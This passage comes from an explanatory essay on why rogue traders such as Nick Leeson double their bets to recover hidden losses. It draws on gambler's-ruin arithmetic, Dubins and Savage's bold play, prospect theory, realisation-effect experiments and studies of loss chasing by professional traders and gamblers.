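| £6m | 1993, before his July recovery | 99.3% | 98.3% |
| £23m | end of 1993 | 97% | 93% |
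| £208m | end of 1994 | 75% | 41% |

These figures depend on hindsight. Nobody knew in 1993 how much Leeson could lose before someone stopped him, and the limit was probably much lower then, because London had not yet got used to sending him huge sums. A lower limit hardly changes the odds of recovering the £6 million loss, since q is above 98 per cent either way, but it makes recovering the £208 million loss unlikely rather than likely.

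Betting on does nothing to reduce the loss on average. A trader who reports a loss of £208 million costs the bank £208 million. One who keeps betting costs it nothing three times out of four and £830 million the fourth time, which averages out at the same £208 million. Only the spread of results has grown, from a standard deviation of zero to one of about £360 million. (Whether the trader has any reason to care about the size of the loss in the fourth case is a question about incentives, and the arithmetic can't settle it.)

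A high q is also less reassuring when a trader has to recover losses repeatedly. Each time a trader with a capacity of £830 million tries to win back £6 million, the chance of ruin is about 1 in 138. If the trader repeatedly falls £6 million behind, the cumulative chance of ruin passes one half after about 96 attempts, which would take less than two years at one attempt a week. With a capacity of £350 million, it would take about 40 attempts.

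### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes fair odds, a fixed capacity and no time limit. It also assumes that the trader stops at zero, which Leeson did not do, and that prices move in small enough steps for the betting to end exactly at K. But prices can jump, and according to the Reserve Bank of Australia, Barings incurred a quarter of its eventual gross losses on a single day. At fair odds, a jump past K doesn't make recovery less likely, but it makes the loss from failing larger than K.

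Leeson's capacity wasn't fixed either, because he could increase it by falsifying records. Brown and Steenbeek reproduce an example from the Singapore inspectors' report. The secret account has bought 27,000 contracts and a client account has sold 30,000, and the exchange wants margin on all 57,000. Leeson's staff enter a fictitious overnight sale of 26,000 contracts in the secret account. The exchange now sees only 5,000 contracts and asks for far less cash. A trader who can do this will recover more often, but has more to lose when recovery fails.

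Trading costs make recovery less likely than the coin game implies, because they tilt the odds against the trader. If the chance of winning each toss is 49 per cent instead of 50, the chance of ten losses in a row rises from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 840, and the gambler now loses an average of 22p on each sequence. Doubling can't turn a losing game into a winning one, because every bet in the sequence loses money on average.

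A very large trader also affects the price. Leeson believed that his buying pushed Nikkei futures up, and some evidence supports this. Almost identical Nikkei contracts traded in Singapore and Osaka, and Brown and Steenbeek compared the two prices every 15 minutes. They found no significant gap between July and October 1994. From November, when Leeson was buying heavily in Singapore, the contract there cost about half a point more than in Osaka, and after the Kobe earthquake about 0.7 of a point more.

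These gaps are tiny for an index at around 18,000 to 20,000. They also persisted after Leeson left, so he can't have been the only cause. The comparison could still understate his influence, since other traders would buy in the cheaper market and sell in the more expensive one, which would pull the Osaka price up too.

Even if his buying did raise the price, selling would have pushed it back down. Closing Barings' positions after the collapse added £100 million to the loss. A trader who has to close a large position therefore needs a paper profit just to break even. If closing the position would cost £50 million, a trader with a hidden loss of £208 million and a capacity of £830 million needs a paper profit of £50 million, which lowers the chance of breaking even from 75 per cent to about 71.

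Deadlines reduce the odds further. The 75 per cent chance of recovering a loss equal to a quarter of capacity depends on having time for a second bet if the first one loses. If the contracts expire or the auditors arrive before the trader can make that second bet, the chance is 50 per cent. Adoboli had set himself such a deadline, because he wanted the money back before his contracts ran out in September. A deadline also rules out small bets, which take too long to recover the loss.

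### Why large bets are best when the odds are bad

The size of the bets makes no difference to q at fair odds, but it matters a great deal at unfavourable odds, where larger bets are better. The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved this for a gambler who must reach a fixed sum or be ruined. The best strategy, which they called bold play, is to stake everything or just enough to reach the target, whichever is less.

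A trader whose hidden loss is less than half of capacity would therefore stake an amount equal to the loss. If that bet fails, the loss doubles and so does the next stake, so bold play is the same as the doubling strategy at this stage. Once the loss exceeds half of capacity, the trader can't cover a stake that large and bets all the remaining capacity.

The next table assumes a hidden loss of £200 million and a capacity of £800 million, round numbers close to Leeson's at the end of 1994. The trader wins each even-money bet 49 per cent of the time, slightly more often than a bet on red wins at European roulette.

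| Stake | Chance of winning back £200m |
|---|---|
| £1m each time | about 1 in 3,000 |
| £10m each time | 43% |
| £50m each time | 69% |
| £200m, then £400m if the first bet loses | 74% |

At fair odds the chance would be 75 per cent in every row. The rows differ because each bet loses 2 per cent of its stake on average, so the cost rises with the total amount staked. With stakes of £1 million, it takes about 30,000 bets on average to reach either end, and these cost about £600 million, which is all the trader could still lose. The bold trader stakes an average of £404 million in total, at a cost of about £8 million.

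To prove that bold play is best, Siegrist checks whether the gambler could ever do better by making some other bet first and playing boldly afterwards. Let V(x) be the chance of success under bold play with x to spend, and let w be the chance of winning a bet. No other first bet of size y helps if

w × V(x + y) + (1 − w) × V(x − y) ≤ V(x).

Siegrist shows that this holds for every permitted bet when w is one half or less.

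Other strategies can do as well as bold play. Suppose the hidden loss is £300 million and capacity is still £800 million. Bold play requires a stake of £300 million. The trader could instead stake £100 million first, then bet whatever is needed to get level. Either way, the chance of recovery is about 61 per cent. A trader who bets less than the full loss may therefore be following an equally good plan.

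When the size of each bet is limited, staking the most allowed is sometimes a mistake, as Schweinsberg (2018) explains in *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted*. Suppose a trader needs £100 million, has £49 million, and may stake no more than £30 million at a time. If the trader stakes £30 million and loses, £19 million is left, and three wins in a row at the largest possible stakes bring the total to only £98 million. If the trader stakes £29 million and loses, £20 million is left, and three such wins bring the total to exactly £100 million. When the chance of winning each bet is low enough, avoiding the need for a fourth win is worth more than the extra £1 million on the first stake.

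Dubins and Savage's result concerns only the chance of reaching the target and isn't a recommendation to bet. At unfavourable odds, a trader who wants the smallest average loss should stop at once.

When the odds are favourable, small bets work better than large ones. With a 51 per cent chance of winning each bet, a trader who stakes £1 million at a time is almost certain to recover the £200 million, while bold play succeeds only 76 per cent of the time. Recovering the money with small bets would take about 10,000 bets on average, so a trader who could predict the market and had enough time should keep the bets small. Very large bets make more sense for someone who cannot predict the market or is running out of time, but they could also come from someone who has not worked out the odds.

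### Did Leeson follow a doubling strategy?

Leeson says in his memoir that he doubled up. Brown and Steenbeek looked for independent evidence in daily records from the Singapore exchange. Leeson was betting that the Nikkei would rise, so if he was doubling, he should have bought more after it fell but had no similar reason to trade more after it rose. If his trades were a large enough part of the market, total trading volume should therefore have gone up the day after a fall but not the day after a rise. Such a pattern would be unusual, because earlier research on 16 American futures markets had found no significant link between volume and price changes.

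Leeson was also betting that Japanese government bonds would fall. Brown and Steenbeek therefore took the return on Nikkei futures minus the return on bond futures as a measure of how his bets had done each day. They then estimated

volume today = α + β × (Nikkei return yesterday − bond return yesterday) + error.

They did this separately for days after a positive difference, when Leeson would have gained, and days after a negative one, when he would have lost. If he was doubling, β should be clearly negative after his losses but not after his gains. They compared three periods of about 75 trading days each.

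| Period | β after gains | β after losses | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 1994 | −374,793 | −399,334 | 0.479 |
| November 1994 to the collapse | 324,560 | −441,181 | 0.010 |
| After the collapse, to June 1995 | −6,410 | −251,528 | 0.150 |

In the middle period, when Leeson was trading most heavily, the Nikkei results fit doubling well. If Nikkei futures did 2 percentage points worse than bonds on one day, the estimate implies about 8,800 extra contracts the next day, on top of a base of about 26,000. The difference between losing and gaining days is significant at the 1 per cent level if only differences in the predicted direction count, and at about the 2 per cent level if both directions do. There was no significant difference before November or after the collapse.

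The results for the last period are less clear-cut than the final column suggests. Taken alone, the link between losses and volume was still significant after Leeson had left. Brown and Steenbeek think this was probably because the sale of his positions was itself pushing the market down.

The same test on bond futures volume found no sign of doubling in any period. Yet Leeson's secret account made up 24 per cent of Singapore's trading in those contracts by November 1994, so if he had been adding heavily to his bond bets after losses, the test should have shown it. He may have doubled only in the Nikkei, or the test may be too crude to detect his doubling.

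The exchange's figures combine everybody's trades, so the test can't identify who was buying. The previous day's returns explained only about 9 per cent of the variation in Nikkei volume on the days after losses, and splitting each 75-day period in two left few days for each estimate. The middle period also includes the Kobe earthquake, after which average daily volume rose sharply in both Singapore and Osaka. Other traders may have been frightened into trading more after bad days. Running the same test on Osaka's volume would have helped check this, but Brown and Steenbeek report it only for Singapore.

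Brown and Steenbeek's second test avoids the problem of identity by using Leeson's own positions, which the Singapore inspectors had listed for each day of his last month. Starting from 26 January 1995, they compared his net position in Nikkei and bond futures with his cumulative gains and losses. The position grew at an increasing rate as the losses mounted, and the relationship was significant at the 1 per cent level.

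This is better evidence, but it covers only about 20 trading days, and anyone who steadily buys more in a falling market will have a growing position and growing losses, whatever the reason for buying. The sales are more informative, because Leeson reduced his position only when he was ahead of where he had been on 26 January, and then only modestly. A doubler would behave this way, although there were few such days.

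Together, the records and the memoir are good evidence that Leeson bought more as he lost more, at least in the Nikkei and at the end. They don't show that he doubled his stake after each loss, as in the coin game, or that he was calculating his chances of recovery when he bought.

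## Why does a loss make people accept more risk?

Continuing to bet at fair odds leaves the average loss unchanged, so a trader who cared only about the average would have no reason to do it. Most people turn down an even chance of winning or losing the same sum, and they dislike such a bet more as the sum grows. Yet people who are already behind often accept it. The best-known explanation comes from *Prospect Theory*, by the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky (1979).

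Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have at the time, rather than by the total wealth they could end up with, as economists had usually assumed. A loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. Each further pound of loss hurts a little less than the one before it, so going from a £100 loss to a £200 loss feels like a bigger step than going from £1,100 to £1,200.

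A value function puts numbers on these feelings. A common version is

v = (size of the gain)^α for a gain, and v = −λ × (size of the loss)^α for a loss.

When α is below 1, each further pound gained or lost counts for less than the one before, and when λ is above 1, losses count for more than gains of the same size. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated α at 0.88 and λ at 2.25.

Suppose someone has to choose between a certain loss of £500 and an even chance of losing £1,000 or nothing. We can leave out λ because it multiplies both options equally. The certain loss causes 500^0.88, or 237, units of pain. The gamble causes half of 1,000^0.88, or 218. Both options cost £500 on average, but the gamble hurts less, so this person gambles.

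### Choices between losses

Kahneman and Tversky put questions of this kind to students and university staff, and between 64 and 95 people answered each one. The sums were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical family took home about 3,000 a month.

| Riskier option | Safer option | Chose the riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | certain loss of 3,000 | 92% |
| 45% chance of losing 6,000 | 90% chance of losing 3,000 | 92% |
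| 25% chance of losing 6,000 | 25% chance of losing 4,000 and 25% chance of losing 2,000 | 70% |
| 20% chance of losing 4,000 | 25% chance of losing 3,000 | 42% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 6,000 | 0.2% chance of losing 3,000 | 30% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | certain loss of 5 | 17% |

The gamble in the first row costs 3,200 on average, yet almost everybody preferred it to a certain loss of 3,000. When people could win these sums instead, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000.

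The value function can't explain the first row by itself. With an exponent of 0.88, the gamble comes out as about 3 per cent more painful than the certain loss, which predicts that people would refuse it. Kahneman and Tversky also proposed that people give too little weight to probable outcomes compared with certain ones. On the 1992 estimates, an 80 per cent chance of a loss gets a weight of only about 67 per cent, which makes the gamble 14 per cent less painful than the certain loss. Much of people's dislike of a certain loss therefore comes from its certainty. Reporting a loss makes it certain, which a trader can avoid by hiding it and continuing to bet.

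The last two rows show the opposite preference. People give very small chances too much weight, so most would rather lose 5 than run a 1 in 1,000 risk of losing 5,000. This also helps explain why people buy insurance.

All these choices were hypothetical, and Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that this raised doubts about how far the results applied elsewhere. They also expected people to become more cautious near a loss that would change their lives, such as one that would force them to sell their house.

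### A reference point that stays put

In another pair of questions, changing the reference point changed what most people chose. Kahneman and Tversky asked one group to imagine that they had received 1,000 and could choose between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000. Of this group, 84 per cent took the certain 500. A second group imagined that they had received 2,000 and had to choose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. This time 69 per cent gambled. Yet both groups were choosing between the same final amounts, either 1,500 for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000.

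After a loss, the reference point may take time to move. Kahneman and Tversky imagine someone who has lost 2,000 in a business venture and can now choose between a certain 1,000 and an even chance of 2,000 or nothing. Someone who has got used to the loss sees both options as gains and will probably take the certain 1,000. Someone who hasn't is more likely to gamble, because they still count from before the loss and see a choice between being 1,000 down for certain and an even chance of being 2,000 down or level.

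The same applies to a trader who has lost £1 million and can stake another £1 million. A trader who has accepted the loss compares doing nothing with winning or losing £1 million. Since losses weigh 2.25 times as much as gains, the bet is only attractive if the chance of winning is at least 69 per cent. A trader who still counts from before the loss compares a certain loss of £1 million with a chance of getting back to zero or falling to £2 million. This trader will accept a 46 per cent chance of winning, even though the odds are unfavourable. (Both figures take the probabilities at face value.)

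The value function also predicts which size of bet a trader will prefer. The next table shows the pain of each option for a trader who is £1 million down and still judges results against breaking even. Pain is scaled so that a certain loss of £1 million scores 1, and all bets are at even odds.

| Stake | Possible results | Pain |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | £1m down | 1.00 |
| £0.5m | £0.5m or £1.5m down | 0.99 |
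| £1m | level or £2m down | 0.92 |
| £2m | £1m up or £3m down | 1.09 |

The most attractive bet is one that would exactly erase the loss. A smaller bet can't bring the trader back to zero. A larger bet could produce a profit, but a pound of profit counts for less than half as much as a pound of loss. If a trader who is £1 million down bets £1 million and loses, he is £2 million down and the most attractive stake is now £2 million. So someone who had never heard of the doubling strategy could end up following it.

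In 1990, the economist Richard Thaler and the psychologist Eric Johnson identified what they called the break-even effect. According to *Dynamic Inconsistency in Risky Choice* (Heimer, Iliewa and colleagues, 2023), they found that people took more risk after a loss only if the gamble could win back what they had lost. *Testing the House Money & Break Even Effects on Blackjack Players*, a Stanford thesis, objects that Thaler and Johnson relied on hypothetical surveys and small laboratory experiments. Some of the experiments used real money, but far less than a bank trader bets.

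### Paper losses and realised losses

In some later experiments, people took more risk after a loss, and in others they took less. Imas (2016), in *The Realization Effect*, argued that the response depends on whether the loss is final, and found that people took less risk after a realised loss and more after a paper loss.

His main experiment consisted of four bets on the roll of a die. Each participant started with an envelope of cash and chose how much to stake each time, up to a limit. They had a 1 in 6 chance of winning seven times the stake, and otherwise they lost it. After the third bet, some participants had to settle up, so anyone who had lost money handed it over from the envelope. The others saw their losses on a screen but kept the cash until after the fourth bet.

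Among the 53 people who had lost all three bets, those who had paid up cut their stake on the fourth by 15 cents on average, while those who had not yet paid raised it by 23 cents. The 38-cent gap was statistically significant. The bets paid back about $1.17 on average for every $1 staked, so staking more was also the more profitable choice.

One explanation is that people keep a separate mental account for each activity. While the account is open, a win can still cancel an earlier loss. Paying the loss in cash closes the account, and people then judge the next bet from a new reference point.

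Merkle, Müller-Dethard and Weber (2020), in *Closing a mental account*, repeated the experiment with 203 people, enough for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original. Each had €8 and could stake up to €2 on each bet. Among the 115 who lost the first three bets, those who had paid their losses cut their stake by 12 cents, much as in the original. Those with paper losses raised theirs by only 4 cents. The 16-cent gap between the groups was less than half the gap in the original and not statistically significant. In the combined data from both experiments, the gap is 24 cents and statistically significant.

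The effect therefore seems to be real but smaller than it first looked. In the larger experiment, people became more careful once they had paid for a loss, but they hardly took more risk while it remained on paper, which is the case most relevant to a hidden loss. Merkle and colleagues also ran the experiment online, where participants closed the account by typing a word. They reproduced Imas's result, but found that small changes to the instructions could disrupt it.

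Merkle and colleagues found that people also bet more after a paper gain than after a realised one, by 22 cents. This may be relevant to Kerviel, who was well ahead when he started building his largest position. But he risked far more than his hidden profit, while 11 of the 12 participants whose winnings were small enough to lose on the last bet staked no more than they had won.

### When the gamble is likely to win

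The die bet is a long shot that usually loses a little and occasionally wins a lot. Merkle and colleagues also tried two other gambles with about the same average return. One had an even chance of paying 2.33 times the stake. The other paid only 1.4 times the stake but won five times out of six. The gap between people with paper losses and people who had paid up was 8 cents for the first gamble and 5 cents for the second, and neither gap was statistically significant. People did not raise their stakes after a paper loss in either gamble.

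The results for the gamble with even odds hinted at the break-even effect. People who had lost too much to recover on the last bet cut their stakes by an average of 38 cents, while those who could still break even raised theirs by 11 cents. But only 22 people had paper losses in this part of the experiment, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

In a large experiment reported in *Dynamic risk preferences under realized and paper outcomes*, Nielsen (2019) let people choose among gambles. Participants tended to pick gambles with likely small gains and rare large losses. They then took less risk after a loss and more after a gain, the reverse of loss chasing. Whether the outcome was realised or only on paper made little difference.

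These results make it harder to explain rogue trading by the realisation effect, because doubling the bet after each loss also produces likely small gains and a rare large loss.

### Plans to stop

Many people expect to stop when they lose. Heimer and colleagues compared plans with behaviour using the records of 187,521 customers of an online broker, who were betting mostly on exchange rates. For each trade, customers had to set loss and gain limits at which it would close automatically, but they could move either limit later. The largest group, 46 per cent, usually set the loss limit closer than the gain limit, so they planned to get out after a small loss and hold on for a larger gain.

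Once the traders had a paper loss, they most often responded by moving the loss limit further away. When they were ahead, they tended to sell before reaching the gain limit. On the median trade, after allowing for borrowed money, the gain limit was initially 3.9 percentage points further away than the loss limit, but by the time the trade closed, the loss limit was 5.5 points further away than the gain limit.

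Some customers may have moved their limits because they had learned something new about the market. Heimer and colleagues ruled out this explanation in an experiment in which two groups of 99 people could bet 50 cents at fair, even odds up to 26 times. One group had to set limits in advance and could not change them. Of those who went on to bet, 84 per cent set a lower limit on losses than on gains, and the average gain limit was more than three times the loss limit. The other group decided as they went along and could stop at any time. They were over 20 percentage points more likely to continue after losing the first bet than after winning it.

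If people had followed their plans, 49 per cent would have finished with a loss and 40 per cent with a gain. Among those who decided as they went along, 36 per cent finished with a loss and 48 per cent with a gain. Chasing produced more winners but also larger losses, as doubling does.

Prospect theory can account for this change of mind. A plan to stop after small losses turns a series of even bets into a small chance of a large win, which is attractive at the outset because people give small chances too much weight. Once they are losing, the large win is less likely, and stopping as planned means accepting a certain loss instead of taking another chance to break even, so the plan no longer appeals to them.

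Some participants seemed to expect this. People were 13 percentage points more likely to start betting if they could set binding limits than if they had to decide as they went along. In a further experiment, people were just as likely to start when they could change their limits later, but most then broke them.

A bank's loss limit is meant to be binding, but a trader who hides the loss can keep moving the limit, as the broker's customers could. The comparison is loose because Heimer and colleagues' participants could only bet for longer after a loss, whereas Leeson and Adoboli raised the stake.

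Prospect theory can also predict too much persistence. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack (2015) show that an investor who behaves as the theory describes, and doesn't foresee abandoning earlier plans, may never stop betting if the market offers enough different ways to bet. They consider this unrealistic for a wide range of situations. It sounds a little like Leeson, but most people who gamble eventually stop.

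### Does this explain a trader with a hidden loss?

A hidden loss resembles a paper loss. The trader has not reported it, the bank has not charged it to anybody's results, and a successful bet could still erase it. Even if the trader has closed the losing position and so realised the loss, the mental account may remain open because the bank's books still show no loss. The trader would then keep measuring gains and losses from where they stood before the loss, perhaps for years.

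Applying these experiments to traders who hide losses is an inference, because nobody in them was hiding a loss from an employer. The nearest evidence comes from an earlier version of Imas's paper, *The Realisation Effect*, in which people could choose when to realise their losses. This freedom could lower their earnings when chasing losses was a bad bet. A trader with a secret account has the same freedom and can leave a loss unrealised as long as it stays hidden.

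Whether the objection about likely gains and rare losses holds depends on how far ahead the trader looks. The next table applies the 1992 estimates, including the probability weights, to two of Leeson's losses given earlier. It assumes fair odds and a loss capacity of £830 million. Reporting the loss always scores 1.

| What the trader considers | Chance of failure | Pain of betting |
|---|---|---|
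| one bet equal to the loss | 50% | 0.84 |
| betting until a £208m loss becomes zero or £830m | 25% | 0.99 |
| betting until a £6m loss becomes zero or £830m | 0.7% | 2.45 |

Under prospect theory, a trader who thinks only about the next bet will take it, whatever the size of the loss. If the trader considered the whole run of bets, he or she would report a £6 million loss to avoid a small chance of losing £830 million, just as people buy insurance against unlikely disasters. With £208 million to hide, reporting the loss and continuing to bet would seem almost equally good. Prospect theory can therefore explain why someone starts doubling bets to recover a small loss only if that person looks just one bet ahead or ignores the small chance of ruin.

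Kahneman and Tversky noted that people sometimes ignore a very unlikely event instead of giving it too much weight, and their theory doesn't settle which will happen. Leeson may have ignored the chance of failure, given how sure he says he had become that doubling would pay off.

When three economists tested private bankers and fund managers, these professionals were cautious about gains and took risks to avoid losses, as prospect theory predicts. But their value function was only slightly curved for losses, and losses bothered them less than they bother most people in laboratory studies. A substantial minority largely ignored losses and focused on what they could gain.

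A losing position encourages risk less if the curve is straighter. If α were 0.95 instead of 0.88, a trader who was £1 million down and still counting from zero would need a 48 per cent chance of winning to stake another million, and would therefore accept only slightly unfavourable odds. A weaker dislike of losses makes betting more attractive even to a trader who has accepted the loss. If losses weighed 1.5 times as much as gains, that trader would need a 60 per cent chance of winning instead of 69. So it may matter less for professionals whether they have accepted a loss.

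All these calculations also assume that the money is the trader's own, when it is the bank that bears the loss. The trader stands to lose a bonus, a job or his freedom, and these don't grow in proportion to the amount hidden.

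## Do gamblers and honest traders chase losses too?

Many traders on the floor of a futures exchange bet their own money and have no employer to hide a loss from. If they also take more risk after losing, then some of what Leeson and Adoboli did was ordinary behaviour that concealment didn't cause.

### Morning losses and afternoon bets

The economists Joshua Coval and Tyler Shumway looked for loss chasing among people who traded US Treasury bond futures at the Chicago Board of Trade in 1998. Their records covered more than 5 million transactions by 1,082 traders. They studied the 426 who had traded for themselves on at least 100 days and made at least 1,500 trades. They compared each trader's profit or loss in the morning with the risk that trader took in the afternoon.

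Traders who lost money in the morning had a 31.2 per cent chance of taking above-average risk in the afternoon, compared with 27 per cent after a morning gain, according to Bathala's (2005) summary of Coval and Shumway's article *Do Behavioral Biases Affect Prices?* After a loss, they also placed more trades, made larger ones and built up bigger positions. But the difference in risk-taking is small, since a trader who lost on 125 mornings in a year would take above-average risk on only about five more afternoons than if all those mornings had ended in a gain.

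Chasing also affected prices. Traders who had lost in the morning were about 15 per cent more likely than those who had gained to buy above the previous price or sell below it. These price changes reversed faster than others because other traders bet against them, so somebody chasing a loss tended to buy at a price that soon fell.

The 100-day trading requirement may make loss-chasing look milder than it was, because the 426 traders would not include anyone who chased losses so hard in January that they were broke by March.

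Garvey, Murphy and Wu (2005), in *Do Losses Linger?*, report that Peter Locke and Steven Mann also found that traders at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange took more risk after losses. In a separate study, *Professional trader discipline and trade disposition*, Locke and Mann (2005) found that professional traders held losing positions longer than winning ones, but saw no sign that this reduced their profits. But the team of American stock traders that Garvey and Murphy (2004) studied in *Are Professional Traders Too Slow to Realize Their Losses?* made more than $1.4 million and would have made more if it had not sold its winners so much faster than its losers. Holding on to a loser is a milder response than raising the stake, since it requires no action.

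Garvey, Murphy and Wu studied people whose work was closer to a bank trader's. For a year from June 2002, they followed all 150 traders who bet an American securities firm's money on shares. The traders typically kept 70 to 80 per cent of any profit but had to cover all their net losses. They had to close every position by the end of the day and held each one for 13 minutes on average.

The next table shows how much risk they took in the afternoon, by four measures. Each figure is the difference from the trader's own average, in standard deviations. (A standard deviation is a measure of how much that trader's afternoons usually varied.)

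| Afternoon risk | After a morning gain | After a morning loss | After the largest fifth of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trades | −0.04 | +0.05 | +0.16 |
| Average size of trade | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Total amount traded | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.26 |
| Price change per completed trade | −0.06 | +0.07 | +0.34 |

The traders took barely any extra risk after a typical morning loss but noticeably more after a large one. They did not take much extra risk after large morning gains. This suggests that they were reacting to the losses and not just to a turbulent market, which could lead to busy afternoons after large gains as well as large losses.

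Traders' habits mattered far more to their afternoon risk-taking than the morning's result. When Garvey and colleagues estimated the two effects together, the amount of risk a trader had taken in the morning predicted afternoon risk four to twenty times as strongly as the morning's profit or loss did. It is also unclear how many of the traders chased losses. When the researchers estimated the effect of the morning's result for each trader separately and averaged the estimates, the effects on the number of trades and the total amount traded were no longer statistically significant.

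The average trader lost about $11,400 over the year. Those who clearly took more risk after morning losses lost $4,300 to $14,400 more than the rest, depending on which of four measures of risk was used, and three of the four differences were statistically significant. Chasing may have caused the extra losses, or less skilful traders may have been more inclined to chase.

### Professionals who become more cautious

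Other professionals, by contrast, take more risk after gains. In *The house money effect and local traders on the Sydney Futures Exchange*, Frino, Grant and Johnstone (2008) found this among floor traders much like those in Chicago. They found no significant evidence that losses drove the traders' behaviour. *Prior Consequences and Subsequent Risk Taking*, a study of Taiwan's options market, also found that traders, including professional dealers, took above-average risk in the afternoon after morning gains.

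The clearest evidence of caution comes from large investment funds. *Institutional Investors, Past Performance, and Dynamic Loss Aversion* (O'Connell and Teo, 2009) studied the currency trades of 512 funds from 1995 to 2002 and found that they cut their risk sharply after losses and raised it slightly after gains. In an average week, a result $3.4 million better than expected led a fund to add about $960,000 to its currency holdings over the next four weeks. This effect is also small, since the average fund held about $145 million in currencies, but funds responded more strongly and for longer to losses than to gains.

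O'Connell and Teo think an automatic rule to sell after a large loss is probably not the main reason for this caution, because the funds also cut their risk after small losses. They suggest that fund managers take losses hard because they manage other people's money and their results are often public. The managers reacted more strongly to losses late in the calendar year, when a loss would soon show up in their annual results.

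The time available to recover may also matter. The stock traders in Garvey and colleagues' study had only an afternoon to recover their losses before the firm printed their results for the day. A fund manager who has lost money on a currency has weeks or months to make it back, and may see less need to hurry. But time can't be the whole explanation, because O'Connell and Teo cite earlier research in which managers of growth-oriented funds took more risk in the second half of the year if the first half had gone badly.

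Traders on the stock desk took more risk after losing even though a manager watched every trade, so supervision does not neatly separate the two groups either. Supervision may have kept the increase small, but Garvey and colleagues had no unsupervised desk for comparison.

None of this explains why floor traders in Chicago and Sydney behaved differently. Both groups traded futures for themselves, and both studies looked at gains and losses within a single day. Part of the difference may come from the statistical methods. A study that measures profit on a single scale from large loss to large gain may not distinguish extra risk-taking after losses from reduced risk-taking after gains. Frino and colleagues estimated the two separately. But Garvey and colleagues also separated them, by sorting traders' mornings by size of gain and loss, and still found chasing after large losses. So chasing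 is common among professionals but not universal.

Like the fund managers, Leeson was betting other people's money, but nobody could see his real results. If O'Connell and Teo are right that visible results make managers cautious, hiding a loss would remove one reason for caution. Nobody has tested this directly.

### How gamblers chase

The word "chasing" comes from gambling. The sociologist Henry Lesieur interviewed compulsive gamblers for his 1977 book *The Chase*, which describes how they were drawn in. A gambler loses money, borrows more to win it back, and loses that too. The debt then becomes another reason to bet. As gamblers use up their savings, friends and lenders, they turn to riskier ways of raising money, and some turn to crime. Leeson's search for cash to meet margin calls followed a similar course.

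Chasing losses later became part of the medical definition of gambling disorder. The manual American psychiatrists use, DSM-5, lists nine signs of the disorder, and a diagnosis requires at least four within a year. One is often returning on another day to win back lost money. This is more worrying than playing on for an hour to get even, which many gamblers without a disorder do.

A gambler can chase losses by raising the stake, playing for longer or returning another day, and can do one without the others. Someone who stays at a roulette table all night, betting £5 a spin, is chasing without raising the stake. Participants in Imas's dice experiment could raise their stakes but not play for longer. Heimer and colleagues' online traders did the equivalent of playing for longer when they moved their loss limits. Garvey and colleagues analysed each day as a fresh start, so their main results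 can't show whether one day's loss affected the next day's trading. But returning another day is the kind of chasing most like rogue trading, because a hidden loss lasts from one day to the next.

Betting records can also make gamblers seem to be chasing losses when they aren't. A gambler who loses everything in an online account has to deposit more money to keep playing, while a winner can play on with the winnings. A deposit soon after a loss may therefore mean only that the account was empty.

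In a brain-imaging experiment published in 2008, the neuroscientist Daniel Campbell-Meiklejohn and colleagues gave healthy adults a choice close to the one Leeson faced. After losing money in each round, the volunteers could accept the loss or gamble to recover it, at the risk of doubling it. Brain areas associated with expecting a reward were more active when they chose to gamble, and areas associated with anxiety and conflict were more active when they chose to stop. This suggests that chasing a loss can feel like pursuing a gain, and that stopping can be the more uncomfortable choice. But those areas are active in many situations, so we can't determine from the scans what a volunteer was feeling. Since the volunteers were healthy, the experiment also shows that a person does not need to be addicted to chase a loss.

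### Are rogue traders addicted gamblers?

*The Financial Psychopath Next Door* (Decovny, 2012), an article in a magazine for investment professionals, argues that some traders become compulsive gamblers, often without realising it. They hide small losses, double their positions to recover them and lie about how deeply they are involved. The article describes Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli in a sidebar, but does not report that anyone diagnosed them.

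Leeson called his secret trading an addiction. The table compares simplified versions of the nine signs of gambling disorder with what the traders did and said.

| Sign | How well it fits |
|---|---|
| Returning another day to win back losses | A clear match for Leeson and Adoboli |
| Lying about the extent of the betting | A clear match, but anyone hiding a loss has to lie |
| Putting a job or relationship at risk | All four risked their jobs, and Adoboli spoke of strain on his relationship |
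| Relying on others for money to get out of trouble | Leeson kept asking London for cash, but to support the bank's positions rather than to pay his own debts |
| Needing larger stakes for the same excitement | The stakes grew, but a larger loss also takes a larger bet to recover |
| Being preoccupied with betting | Hiding the trades took constant attention, whether or not the trader craved the betting |
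| Betting to relieve distress | Leeson and Adoboli described fear and strain, but mainly as a result of the losses |
| Repeatedly trying and failing to cut down | Leeson started again after getting level in July 1993, but one relapse isn't a repeated failure |
| Becoming restless or irritable when cutting down | Only the trader or someone close to him could say |

A generous reader could find four signs of addiction in Leeson's case, but nearly as many in almost any trader who hides a loss and tries to win it back, because the first three signs describe what such a trader does. A trader who is only afraid of being fired would also score highly, so the list doesn't distinguish addiction from fear.

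Unlike gamblers, rogue traders seldom keep their winnings. When Kerviel made €1.4 billion, the money belonged to his bank, and the most he could hope for was a larger bonus. This doesn't rule out addiction, since some people gamble for excitement or status. Christopher Bayer, a psychologist who treats people on Wall Street, told Decovny that money doesn't motivate compulsive gamblers. But he also said that they want to lose and that they boast about their losses. That description fits Leeson badly, because he hid his losses from almost everybody and wrote that he was overjoyed to recover them.

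Bayer's opinion comes from treating patients, not from a study comparing traders who hide losses with traders who don't. One of his patients gambled away more than $2.5 million in a trading account on the New York Mercantile Exchange. The treatment included a rule that the patient set a point in every trade at which he would accept the loss and sell, and he slowly recovered. This is only one case, and the article does not say that he had hidden anything from an employer.

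To diagnose a rogue trader with gambling disorder, a clinician would have to interview him and preferably someone who knew him well. The clinician would need to know whether he had also lost control of betting with his own money, whether he had tried to stop, and how he felt on days when he had nothing to recover. The clinician would also have to rule out a manic episode as a better explanation for the betting. Kerviel's behaviour at the start of 2008, when he was far ahead, would be especially informative.

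Even a reliable diagnosis of all four men would not show that gambling disorder causes rogue trading. Researchers would also need to know how many of the men's colleagues had the disorder but never hid a loss. If it were equally common among honest traders, it would explain very little.

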